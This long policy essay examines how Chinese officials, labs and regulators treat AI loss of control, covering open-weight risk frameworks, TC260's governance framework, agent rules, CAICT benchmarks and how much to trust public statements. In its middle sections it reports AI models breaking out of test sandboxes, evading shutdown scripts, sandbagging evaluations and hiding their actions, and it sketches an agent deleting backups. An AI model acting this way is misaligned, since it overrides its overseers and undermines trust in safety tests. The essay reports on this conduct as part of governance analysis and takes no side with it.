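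In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a companion to the risk framework for open-weight models. Three of the eight contributors to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) work at Z.ai. This is the clearest sign that a commercial developer has taken up the institutes' ideas.

The original framework relies on developers being able to check who their users are and limit what they do, but developers lose those controls once anyone can download a model. In the companion, Tse and colleagues therefore recommend setting lower thresholds for open-weight models and testing what a well-resourced attacker could turn them into. They also add society's resilience to the three existing considerations, which are a model's environment, possible attackers and capabilities. A release crosses the threshold when the danger from those three exceeds what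 society can absorb.

Whether a model is acceptable could therefore depend on whether banks and hospitals have repaired their software. That makes sense, but Tse and colleagues leave the decision to a "holistic judgment" without a numerical limit, so a company eager to release a model could overestimate society's resilience.

Under their version of the zones, a green model gets a full release, a yellow one gets a restricted or staged release, and a red one stays unreleased until the developer re-evaluates it. They cite Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staging. Because the model has dual-use risks, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

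But the document's recommendations are for developers in general, and it contains no promise from Z.ai to follow them. It also leaves out loss of control. Tse and colleagues say no substantial evidence shows that open release makes this risk worse, and that they will add it if such evidence appears. This is reasonable for current models, since a closed model can also escape control. It is less convincing for more powerful ones, because a developer might discover a model's hidden aim only after release.

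Tse and colleagues themselves give some of the reasons for concern. A small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and even harmless further training can weaken it. The effects of filtering dangerous material out of the original training data last longer, but filtering mainly limits what a model knows and wouldn't stop it from pursuing the wrong aim. They do recommend that developers disclose whether anyone monitors a model's full reasoning or only its final answers, because a model could plan something harmful while its answers look fine.

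Most other commercial links run in the opposite direction. Shanghai AI Lab built SafeWork-R1 on an Alibaba model and another version on a DeepSeek model. These experiments show that outsiders can add safety training to company models, but not that Alibaba or DeepSeek uses the method. Tsinghua University's website describes Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 risk report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but doesn't name the institutions or mention companies.

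National standards may be a better way to get companies to adopt the yellow and red lines. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". If the group turned the lines into a standard that regulators used, developers would have a strong reason to apply them even if they didn't share the lab's views on AGI. So far this is only a possibility, and it doesn't show that developers apply the lines now.

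### The shortage of independent money

Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety by Chinese researchers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Many of the research groups are at universities. ChinaTalk finds that independent safety work in China has "basically no money", though broad donation figures don't show how much reaches independent researchers.

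ChinaTalk points to the way China regulates giving. The 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party and steers donors towards causes the state already supports. A lack of private wealth can't be the explanation, because China has hundreds of billionaires. In 2023 Chinese charities received about $21 billion, against $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67% of the American one. Health and education together received 62% of Chinese donations.

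Foreign donors can't easily make up the difference. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, with public-security authorities overseeing the process. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, but little of that could reach Chinese groups even if donors wanted to send it.

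Large state-backed bodies with many other duties therefore do most of the work. Shanghai AI Lab produces about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research, but it divides its attention between safety and capability work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also trains models. Outside these bodies and a few underfunded doctoral programmes, graduates who worry about superintelligence have almost nowhere to work on the problem. ChinaTalk describes AI safety in China as more of a hobby than a career.

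State support can pay for thousands of chips, which few charities could afford, and researchers close to the standards committees may have more influence than an independent group with a better idea. A Beijing science and technology project supported Zeng's work on super co-alignment, so public funders will evidently pay for speculative research on superintelligence. But researchers who rely on the state have less freedom to pursue questions that officials consider strange or unwelcome.

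They also have fewer independent colleagues who could prove them wrong. To test super co-alignment properly, another team would have to build empathetic agents at scale, spend months trying to make them deceive their overseers, and publish the results even if the idea failed. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for that work, and a state laboratory may prefer to fund its own proposals.

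## What Party and government documents say about losing control of AI

Chinese officials have warned about losing control of AI in speeches, Party magazines, ministry policies and technical documents. The warnings grew stronger during 2026, and in November an article in the Party's theory journal raised the possibility that AI could threaten human survival. Regulators have also begun writing rules for AI agents. Most of this material is about developers' duty to keep control, and much less of it is about how they could do so with a system more capable than its supervisors.

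### Political weight and legal force

Officials throughout the government take their priorities from Xi Jinping's speeches, but nobody can fine a company such as Alibaba for ignoring one. A mandatory national standard has far less prestige, but China's Standardisation Law bars companies from selling products or services that fail to meet it. The documents below are ordered roughly from the highest authority to the lowest.

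| Level | Document | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Xi Jinping's speech, July 2026 | No, but it guides the officials who write the rules |
| Party journal | *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion", November 2026 | No |
| Minister | State security minister Chen Yixin's article, September 2026 | No |
| Ministries | Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | It sets duties for developers |
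| National standard | Mandatory standard on agent safety, still in draft | Yes, once it takes effect |
| Technical committee | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) | No |
| State think tank | Tests and reports by CAICT | No |

China has no comprehensive AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into such a law, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Legal scholars have also proposed texts. Concordia AI describes an unofficial outline from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would require developers to monitor their largest models throughout the models' lives, to prevent catastrophes caused by technical loss of control.

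Some people close to the security services also want faster lawmaking. Fu Xiaoqiang heads the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to Chinese intelligence. In late November he wrote on the front page of *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, that institutions were not keeping up with technology. But Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that the dangers he described were deepfakes, manipulation of public opinion and biased algorithms. A law written to address those dangers could leave out superintelligence.

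### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. He asked the audience how people should get along with machines that begin to think, how safety can be guaranteed when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the gap between rich and poor countries keeps widening. Xinhua, the state news agency, repeats these questions in its commentary *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026).

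He answered with four proposals, on open development, safety, exchange between civilisations and global governance. In the safety proposal, the most relevant here, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to risks within the technology and from its use, according to The Straits Times. Xinhua's commentator adds that AI should be a "trusted tool" for humanity and that governments should put in place laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

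The word *kekong* ("controllable") often doesn't specify who is in control, but "human control" is less ambiguous, because it can't refer only to the state's control over what a chatbot says about politics. Xi implied that companies must stay in control of their AI systems, but he didn't explain how to train one that is smarter than its engineers so that it stays under their control.

The speech influenced the people who write technical guidance. Two months later, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the third version of its AI safety framework. The preface's opening sentence also appears almost word for word in Xinhua's commentary, and in the same preface TC260 promises to look for the right answers to Xi's four questions. The framework's principle on preventing loss of control repeats the list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and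 ends with Xi's phrase about human control.

### Human survival in the Party press

The strongest warning came in an article published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals that conflicted with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

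The *Qiushi* article contained no call to slow AI development, so a reader could accept its whole warning and still support building more capable models as fast as possible. The warning's weight also depends on whose view it was, because *Qiushi* publishes both leaders' speeches and commentaries of much lower standing. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the article as the journal's own opinion and not as a change in policy.

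The Chinese term *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) can mean an "intelligence explosion", which in English usually refers to runaway self-improvement, but some Chinese readers take it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The warning about goals is clearer, because an AI system whose goals depart from what people expect is misaligned under either translation.

In June 2026, Yang Jianlei wrote in the Party theory magazine *Hongqi Wengao* that AI was a production tool with no consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility of its own, not "digital life" or an all-powerful black box (Yang 2026, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*). He thought panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes. A July commentary in the Party magazine *Qiushi*, published under the pen name Wen Ping (2026), made a similar point in its title, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a tool of people").

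*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), published on *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July, argues that AI could escape control even if it is only a tool. It discusses two OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills, while looking for material about the test. Zhong argues that a goal and enough tools were sufficient for the models to do this, without malice or consciousness, and compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers.

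Zhong then argued that even if a developer could guarantee that every sentence a model produces is safe, the model might still combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into something harmful that its designers never imagined. Refusal training addresses the sentences but not these combinations of operations. Zhong wanted developers to define what an agent may decide, keep its actions traceable and improve its built-in safety.

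These requests are sensible, but they don't include a method. Zhong blamed the incident partly on America's market-led approach. That explanation looked weaker a month later, when Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was developed under Chinese regulation, had the same kind of failure and got out of a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

The best account of the alignment problem in the Party press came from a scientist, Yi Zeng, whose proposal for super co-alignment had appeared the year before. *People's Daily*, the Party's official newspaper, interviewed him in January (人民日报, 2026). Zeng repeated his doubts about human feedback and his preference for built-in empathy, and said it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety.

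A Party newspaper had printed a mild call to slow down ten months before *Qiushi* printed a warning that didn't include such a call. Zeng was speaking for himself, and the interview created no policy. But editors at *People's Daily* evidently thought superalignment was suitable for general readers, which makes it hard to argue that Chinese companies avoid the subject because it is forbidden.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

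China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a ranking of AI risks on 13 September 2026 with very different priorities. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект*, which follows a *Newsweek* report, gives all six:

1. Threats to political security, especially from hostile forces that use foreign AI models to spread false or harmful messages.
2. Attacks on critical infrastructure.
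3. Foreign intelligence services extracting sensitive data.
4. Restrictions on technology exports.
5. Challenges to social control.
6. The use of AI in modern warfare.

In *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, Thorbecke summarises the top of the list slightly differently, with damage to social stability from deepfakes and large-scale influence operations first and cyberthreats second. She points out that Chen did not mention human extinction. None of the six risks is a system that pursues its own aims, either. Chen was mostly worried about what people, particularly foreigners, might do with AI, and he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible dangers to Chinese infrastructure.

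An intelligence chief is likely to write about hostile states, so Chen's list is weak evidence of what the rest of the government thinks. But it shows that a call for stronger AI *anquan* may have little to do with alignment. A company could respond to all six concerns by protecting its networks, blocking political content and buying Chinese chips, without making its next model any better aligned.

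### Three versions of the governance framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework contains the most detailed official account of how people might lose control of AI. The committee has published a new version every September since 2024, under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the CAC.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How control might fail | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | The same might follow a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence | Self-improvement might outrun human foresight, and models already evade some controls |
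| Response | General principles and countermeasures | More than 30 measures for stages from research to use, with kill switches and version rollback | Controls that match the level of risk, with a separate framework for agents |

Even the first version said that nobody could rule out AI competing with humans for control in the future. Version 2.0 added the leap in intelligence to this scenario and introduced a principle called "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also found that version 2.0 showed growing concern about loss of control and about people abusing open-source models.

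Version 2.0 was also more practical. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Besides kill switches, version 2.0's technical measures include work on explaining models' decisions, as well as adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberate attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Under the framework, developers should check other companies' tools for weaknesses before deployment, keep logs while a system runs, and be able to return to an earlier version of a model. Regulators and companies should share databases of risks.

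In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes reports of models that were instructed to shut down but kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Other models reportedly recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. TC260 concludes that such behaviour creates new problems for interrupting AI systems and for trusting safety tests.

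The framework's largest change on this subject is in how it classifies the risks. Loss of control is still among the "derivative" risks, which AI creates for society as a whole. But TC260 now also lists deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions among the risks inherent in models themselves. It gives agents their own category, which includes the danger that an agent with a legitimate task will decide to launch a cyberattack to complete it. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the new category in a state television interview, reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), by saying that what agents do in the virtual world now affects the physical one.

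The preface also covers recursive self-improvement. TC260 writes that models have begun to optimise and improve themselves at an accelerating pace. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether this could go beyond what people can foresee and control. Alibaba and Z.ai announced their self-improvement work in the same month, so TC260 was describing something Chinese companies were already doing.

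Two of the technical risks in version 3.0 bear directly on those companies' work. The first is that repeated training on poor-quality synthetic data can build up errors and biases. Z.ai's closed loop depends on such model-generated data, since each model produces training data for its successors. The second is that alignment may be inadequate during training, so that a model fails to absorb the safety rules. TC260 describes both risks accurately. For catastrophic risks, it calls for research into rules that everyone could agree on, which implies that it does not think such rules exist yet.

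TC260 raises concerns about both closed and open models. It objects that developers of closed models design the safeguards alone, so outsiders cannot easily audit them. It warns that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open models, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. The warnings about open models apply to most of China's leading developers.

The framework also uses *shikong* for a single warehouse robot or a fleet of vehicles going wrong. TC260 counts foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software among the risks inherent in AI. It also calls promoting innovation the "first priority", though it wants prompt action on any risk to human survival.

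### Who has to follow the framework

According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC guided the work on version 3.0, and TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, along with research institutes and companies. The framework is guidance rather than law, but developers still have reasons to take it seriously. Wen called it a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, and thought that firms following it would also earn more trust from customers.

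Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework proposes three layers of testing: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says testers should keep changing the content and setting of tests as the technology develops. That would make it harder to train a model to pass a particular test. The framework also grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, so that stronger systems get stronger controls.

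Together these provide two parts of a plan, an outside check and the beginnings of a trigger. But Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said on the framework's release that some areas still lacked regular professional testing, including whether safety guardrails work. If inspectors do not yet routinely test the guardrails on today's models, they are a long way from being able to certify that a superhuman model is under control.

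### Rules for AI agents

Regulators have done the most about agents, partly because of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. In February, the industry ministry warned about some versions of it through its database of software flaws. China's cybersecurity emergency team then warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick it into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's nickname. According to Concordia AI, these warnings developed into guidance for users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. A draft TC260 guide covered the agent's use from installation to removal.

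In May, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. It names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to a version of a Reuters report in The Standard. Developers must improve their ability to detect improper behavior by agents, intervene, block it and recover from it. They must also guard against poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

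Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers starts deleting backups to free disk space. Under the policy, its developer should be able to detect the deletions, stop them and restore the files from other copies. These measures give the developer control over an agent acting on a bad plan, whether the cause is an attacker, a bug or a misaligned goal.

It works because an engineer can recognise that deleting the backups is wrong. If a superhuman agent redesigned the company's entire network, the developer would not know what to monitor for, and the user would have the final say over a proposal they did not understand.

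China is also preparing a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes, bypass safety limits and attack real systems.

The standard could do more for alignment than the May policy if it required evidence about an agent's aims as well as its permissions. For example, it might require developers to test whether an agent behaves the same way when it believes nobody is watching, and to keep it off the market if it doesn't. TC260's other priorities for 2026 include related standards on safety guardrails and on classifying AI applications by risk.

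### CAICT's tests and priorities

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, could supply some of the tests. In February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, the first to have a category for frontier safety. The category covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness in models and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT also added tests of agents and of AI in particular industries, such as energy and finance.

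The new category brings CAICT much closer to the questions relevant to superintelligence, but its published results lag behind. In 2025 it narrowed its focus to hallucinations and the security of coding models. For the first quarter of 2026 it tested agents that run on users' devices and found that they rarely generated harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

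CAICT has reportedly ranked loss of control related to AGI as a medium-to-low priority. That would fit the order of its tests, which started with problems customers already face. A ranking like this can be reasonable for a body that advises today's industry, but it becomes a mistake if everyone else assumes that CAICT is handling the problem.

*人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report by the think tank CAICT that offers companies a practical framework for AI safety, says that defences against AI risks are still exploratory, that testing is getting harder and that traditional management struggles to adapt. Even a complete set of frontier tests would only measure whether a model deceives people or escapes, and the developer would still have to find a way to train one that doesn't.

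### Are binding rules a better foundation than company plans?

A serious argument for China's approach is that companies can't drop a mandatory national standard. Western companies have weakened or abandoned their own promises, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team. A mandatory standard would also apply to developers that have published no safety framework, such as DeepSeek.

Rules on present systems also give people experience that any alignment plan would need. Staff who have practised stopping an agent will be better prepared to stop a more dangerous one, and regulators who have investigated a dozen sandbox escapes will find the next one easier to recognise. The incidents involving OpenAI's models and Kimi K3 were small losses of control, and it makes sense to learn from them while people can still understand what happened.

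The argument is weaker for work done before a product exists. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt research and development that stays inside a company. Alibaba's month of self-improvement and Z.ai's self-training system are both internal. If the agent standard follows the same pattern, its strictest checks will begin after the riskiest stage of development has finished. China also has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated, so officials may not see that stage at all.

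A standard can also only require what engineers already know how to do. Regulators can require seat belts because somebody has invented them. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to align a superhuman system. That research has to come first, and neither the ministry policy nor CAICT's benchmark requires any company to do it.

But a regulator could require the parts of a plan that don't depend on a solution, such as a named person who can stop a training run. These rules would apply equally to Alibaba and Z.ai, so neither would fall behind the other by following them.

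Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026 that development should come first. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their design limits or change their own goals, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, which relays his remarks from the *South China Morning Post*. Gao was arguing for light regulation, but the restriction might well apply to Z.ai's planned system, which would rewrite its own code. To enforce the restriction, an inspector would need to tell whether a model's goals had changed, and alignment researchers can't yet do that reliably.

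## How to weigh a statement and a silence

Gao Wen advises the Chinese government on AI but can't restrict anyone's system, so he gave up nothing when he told a forum in Hong Kong which systems regulators should restrict. Much of what Chinese speakers have said about superintelligence is similar: they made sensible public statements without giving anything up. Deciding how much of it to believe takes some care, and deciding what to infer when a company such as DeepSeek publishes nothing takes more.

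### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative. Two drivers who meet on a narrow lane will trust each other's hand signals, because neither gains by lying. Cheap talk is less reliable when the speaker benefits from being believed whether or not the statement is true. A careless AI company wants regulators, customers and recruits to think it is careful just as much as a careful one does.

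A costly signal is a statement or act that would be expensive for someone who did not mean it, and so is evidence that they do. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $10 million to a company (the figures here are invented), and the company can earn it by holding each new model for 30 days while outsiders test it. A company that intended to spend a month testing anyway might lose $2 million. One that had planned to rush the model out might lose $30 million in sales. Only the first has a reason to accept the delay. In general, a signal separates the two kinds of company when

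cost to the sincere company < value of the reputation < cost to the insincere company

With cheap talk both costs are zero, so both companies make the same statement and the listener learns nothing.

Warnings about AI are harder to classify than promises. A founder who says the product might escape control seems to be acting against the company's interest, since this could frighten customers. But the warning also advertises how powerful the product is, and it may lead to rules that hurt competitors more. According to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, Chinese media have dismissed American warnings on these grounds. Actions are better evidence than warnings. In Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Sam Altman says OpenAI has slowed its internal development at a real competitive disadvantage. If so, the slowdown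 is good evidence that its concern is sincere, though outsiders mostly have Altman's word for how large the disadvantage is.

### Five tests of a statement

1. Authority: can the speaker commit anyone? When China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts from Yi Zeng's call to put safety first, the editors added that his views were not necessarily the newspaper's.
2. Audience: whom did the speaker want to influence? A diplomat at the United Nations has reasons to sound responsible that a minister writing for Chinese officials does not.
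3. Specificity: could an outsider tell if the speaker broke the promise? Meta's old safety framework had the instruction "Stop" for models that reached its critical threshold. The Future of Life Institute could see the retreat when Meta replaced this with "Develop with Mitigations".
4. Cost: how much money, staff time or delay has the speaker already accepted? A budget that somebody has spent counts for more than one that somebody has announced, as OpenAI's 20% showed.
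5. Conduct: did the speaker then behave as the statement implied, especially when it was inconvenient?

Cost and conduct deserve the most weight because they are the hardest to fake. Specificity matters mostly because it makes conduct possible to check.

A company can also act more cautiously than its policy requires. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in 2026, and now commits to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. Yet Anthropic, like OpenAI, says it has slowed its internal work in recent months. A reader who looked only at the policy would have missed the slowdown, but the policy is still needed to see that the company is free to end it.

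### Four Chinese cases

| | Z.ai's internal strategy | Industry pledges | *Qiushi* article | Shanghai risk framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | High, within Z.ai | High, within each signatory | A senior journal, but no policy | Low over companies |
| Audience | An American nonprofit that was grading the company | A Chinese ministry; foreign governments at Seoul | Party members and officials | Developers and researchers |
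| Specificity | None in public | Clear at Seoul, looser in China | Names the danger, asks for no slowdown | High |
| Cost so far | None visible | Small | Some political awkwardness | Staff time and repeated testing |
| Conduct | Mixed | Poor on publication | Too early to judge | The lab has tested models against it |

Z.ai's claim to have an internal strategy for AGI is almost no evidence that it has one, because the company chose an answer on a form for an organisation that was about to grade it, and nobody outside can inspect the strategy. The claim could still be true. Z.ai's conduct since then gives some support both for and against it. The company released GLM-5.3 in stages, but committed most of a $5 billion fundraising to new models and a system that trains itself. In November, Li reported Tang Jie's admission that self-improvement creates risks for human oversight. This is slightly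 better evidence than the survey answer, because Tang was describing a risk in the project he had just raised money for. But it is still only a warning, and might impress investors as much as worry them.

The industry pledges bind the right people, because the companies that signed them control their own models. Companies may feel more pressure to keep the Chinese pledge than the Seoul one, because they deal regularly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whereas the British and South Korean governments have little power over a developer in Hangzhou. But signing required little of the companies, and the signatories have done badly on disclosure. In the July 2025 version of the pledge, companies promised to disclose their safety governance measures proactively. According to a Concordia AI count reported by NDTV, only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported results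 from safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, though a company could test without reporting.

Printing the *Qiushi* warning about human survival probably had a small political downside. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that in September a foreign ministry spokesman answered American calls for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering". Two months later, the Party's theory journal printed something that an American worried about extinction could quote back at him. Editors who wanted only to support the official rebuttal would have left it out. But according to jacquesthibs, the article appeared on 16 November, three days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors may have had the summit in mind. The warning also differed from a July article in the journal, in which Wen Ping worried about people becoming "data nodes" who submit to algorithms and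 did not mention extinction. The concerns are so different that the two articles are hard to read as stages of one agreed policy.

The Shanghai framework does best on everything except authority. Its thresholds are clear enough for outsiders to argue about, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has twice spent staff time testing models against them. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, judges that the people behind such work have far less institutional power than China's security and industrial ministries. A good next test of conduct would be whether the laboratory holds back one of its own InternLM models because of a yellow or red result, because it would be giving something up and wouldn't need anyone's permission.

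### What translation can change

Judging how specific a statement is depends on translating it accurately. Officials warn, for example, about *shikong*, or loss of control. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the legal scholar Li Qiang (not China's premier of the same name) finds no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. He identifies two senses, one in which a system fails to run according to its rules or to what people intended, and another in which people lose the ability to manage it. A chatbot that invents a court case has failed in the first sense, even though its developer can still fully manage it.

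Li's examples include "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, by which he means that extremists could use AI to learn how to make them. English speakers would call this misuse. Someone who counts every use of *shikong* in Chinese policy documents as a reference to rogue AI will therefore overestimate how much officials worry about it.

"Control" is also ambiguous, and Li uses two standards from international law to distinguish its meanings. A state has overall control of an armed group if it finances, equips and helps to plan the group's operations. It has effective control of a particular act only if it ordered that act. A company running 10,000 coding agents could easily have overall control of them but lack effective control of a particular act, such as one agent deleting backups, because nobody ordered it. Xi did not specify a standard when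 he demanded that AI stay under human control, and his demand would be much harder to meet if it required effective control.

Translators also leave things out. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, analysed 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. He reports that one translator turned Dario Amodei's "CCP" into "large state entities", and that a financial news site published a nearly complete translation without the paragraph that called the Party a threat. A Chinese reader of these versions would get Amodei's argument about AI without its politics. An English summary of a Chinese text could likewise keep a frightening sentence about superintelligence and drop the preceding page about chips and development.

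Readers should check whether an English text is official, because the government words its official English texts for foreigners, and should look for the Chinese beside it. The newsletter Sinocism handled Wen Ping's article well. It translated the text with Claude, had an editor revise the translation, labelled it as machine-translated and edited, and printed every paragraph in both languages.

### Three readings of what Beijing wants

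Some observers think China is starting to take extreme risk seriously. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, argues that China has shown willingness to cooperate on AI governance since at least 2017. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, compared uncontrolled AI to a runaway wild horse and said people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. At Davos in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition could produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everybody ignores. Andrew Yao, a leader of China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, said sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people.

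Concordia AI's work supports a more cautious version of this view. It has documented the growth of Chinese safety research, the institutes' red lines and the rules for agents, all of which require someone in China to act. MIRI's evidence is weaker because it consists of statements, and because MIRI set out to collect encouraging ones. Most of the officials it quotes were also speaking to foreigners, at Davos, the United Nations or international conferences in Shanghai.

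A second group thinks Beijing's main worry is political and social stability. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers fear deepfakes of their leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, psychological dependence on AI, and unrest that could grow into a movement able to topple the Party. State security minister Chen Yixin expressed a similar worry when he wrote that hostile uses of AI could threaten "political security, institutional security and ideological security", according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

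Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, asked models from Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and replied with a template about the government's work for all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model suggested a few, alongside praise for national unity. The companies evidently put effort into making their models behave this way. That effort is strong evidence about their priorities, though it does not show how much effort they put into anything else.

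Lee describes the Chinese debate as one between control and speed, rather than between safety and speed as in America. The Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator, the CAC, mostly favour control, while the state planner and the industry ministry mostly favour speed. The latter two have to meet the targets of the government's "AI+" programme, under which adoption of AI agents and smart devices should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. None of these bodies is responsible for addressing the risks of superintelligence, though Lee notes that the CAC's latest framework covers loss of control.

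Confidence in the state may also explain some of the calm. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report, Lily Kuo writes that the response to a rogue AI in Beijing could be to pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest the people responsible. An official who believes this might accept every warning about misaligned AI and still not worry. The belief is reasonable for an AI running in one Chinese data centre, but much less so once copies are running in other countries.

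On the third reading, talk about AI safety is useful diplomacy. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, formerly senior director for China on Joe Biden's National Security Council, recalls that Beijing at first gave American requests to discuss AI safety "the cold shoulder". It later saw that the world was looking to both powers for leadership and that talking had little downside. Chinese writers also cite loss of control when arguing about other matters. In an editorial criticising Amodei, the state-backed *Global Times* wrote that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control. Zhong, writing on *Qiushi*'s website about OpenAI's escaped models, ended by appealing against stretching the idea of national security, a standard Chinese complaint about American chip controls.

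### Evidence that would separate the readings

China has changed its mind about a global risk before. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) describes how Beijing once treated climate change as mostly other countries' problem. It helped found the international climate panel in 1988 but resisted binding commitments, and some Chinese commentators called low-carbon policy a Western conspiracy to hold China back. Then 12 government agencies spent four years studying how a warmer climate would affect China. Their report, published in 2006, found that warming already threatened ecosystems and food security. In 2011 clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan, and the talk of a Western conspiracy stopped.

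Chan thinks the belief is genuine because China is also trying to move away from coal, which it has plenty of. A country that cared only about energy security would burn it. In 2007, a year after the report came out, President Hu Jintao was still insisting that rich countries should cut emissions first. A government's bargaining position can evidently lag behind what its officials have learned at home, so Beijing's rejection of an American slowdown in 2026 is weaker evidence of disbelief than it seems.

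For AI, some developments would be much more likely under one reading than under the others.

| What an observer might see | Reading it would favour |
|---|---|
| A large official study of how loss of control could harm China itself | Extreme risk |
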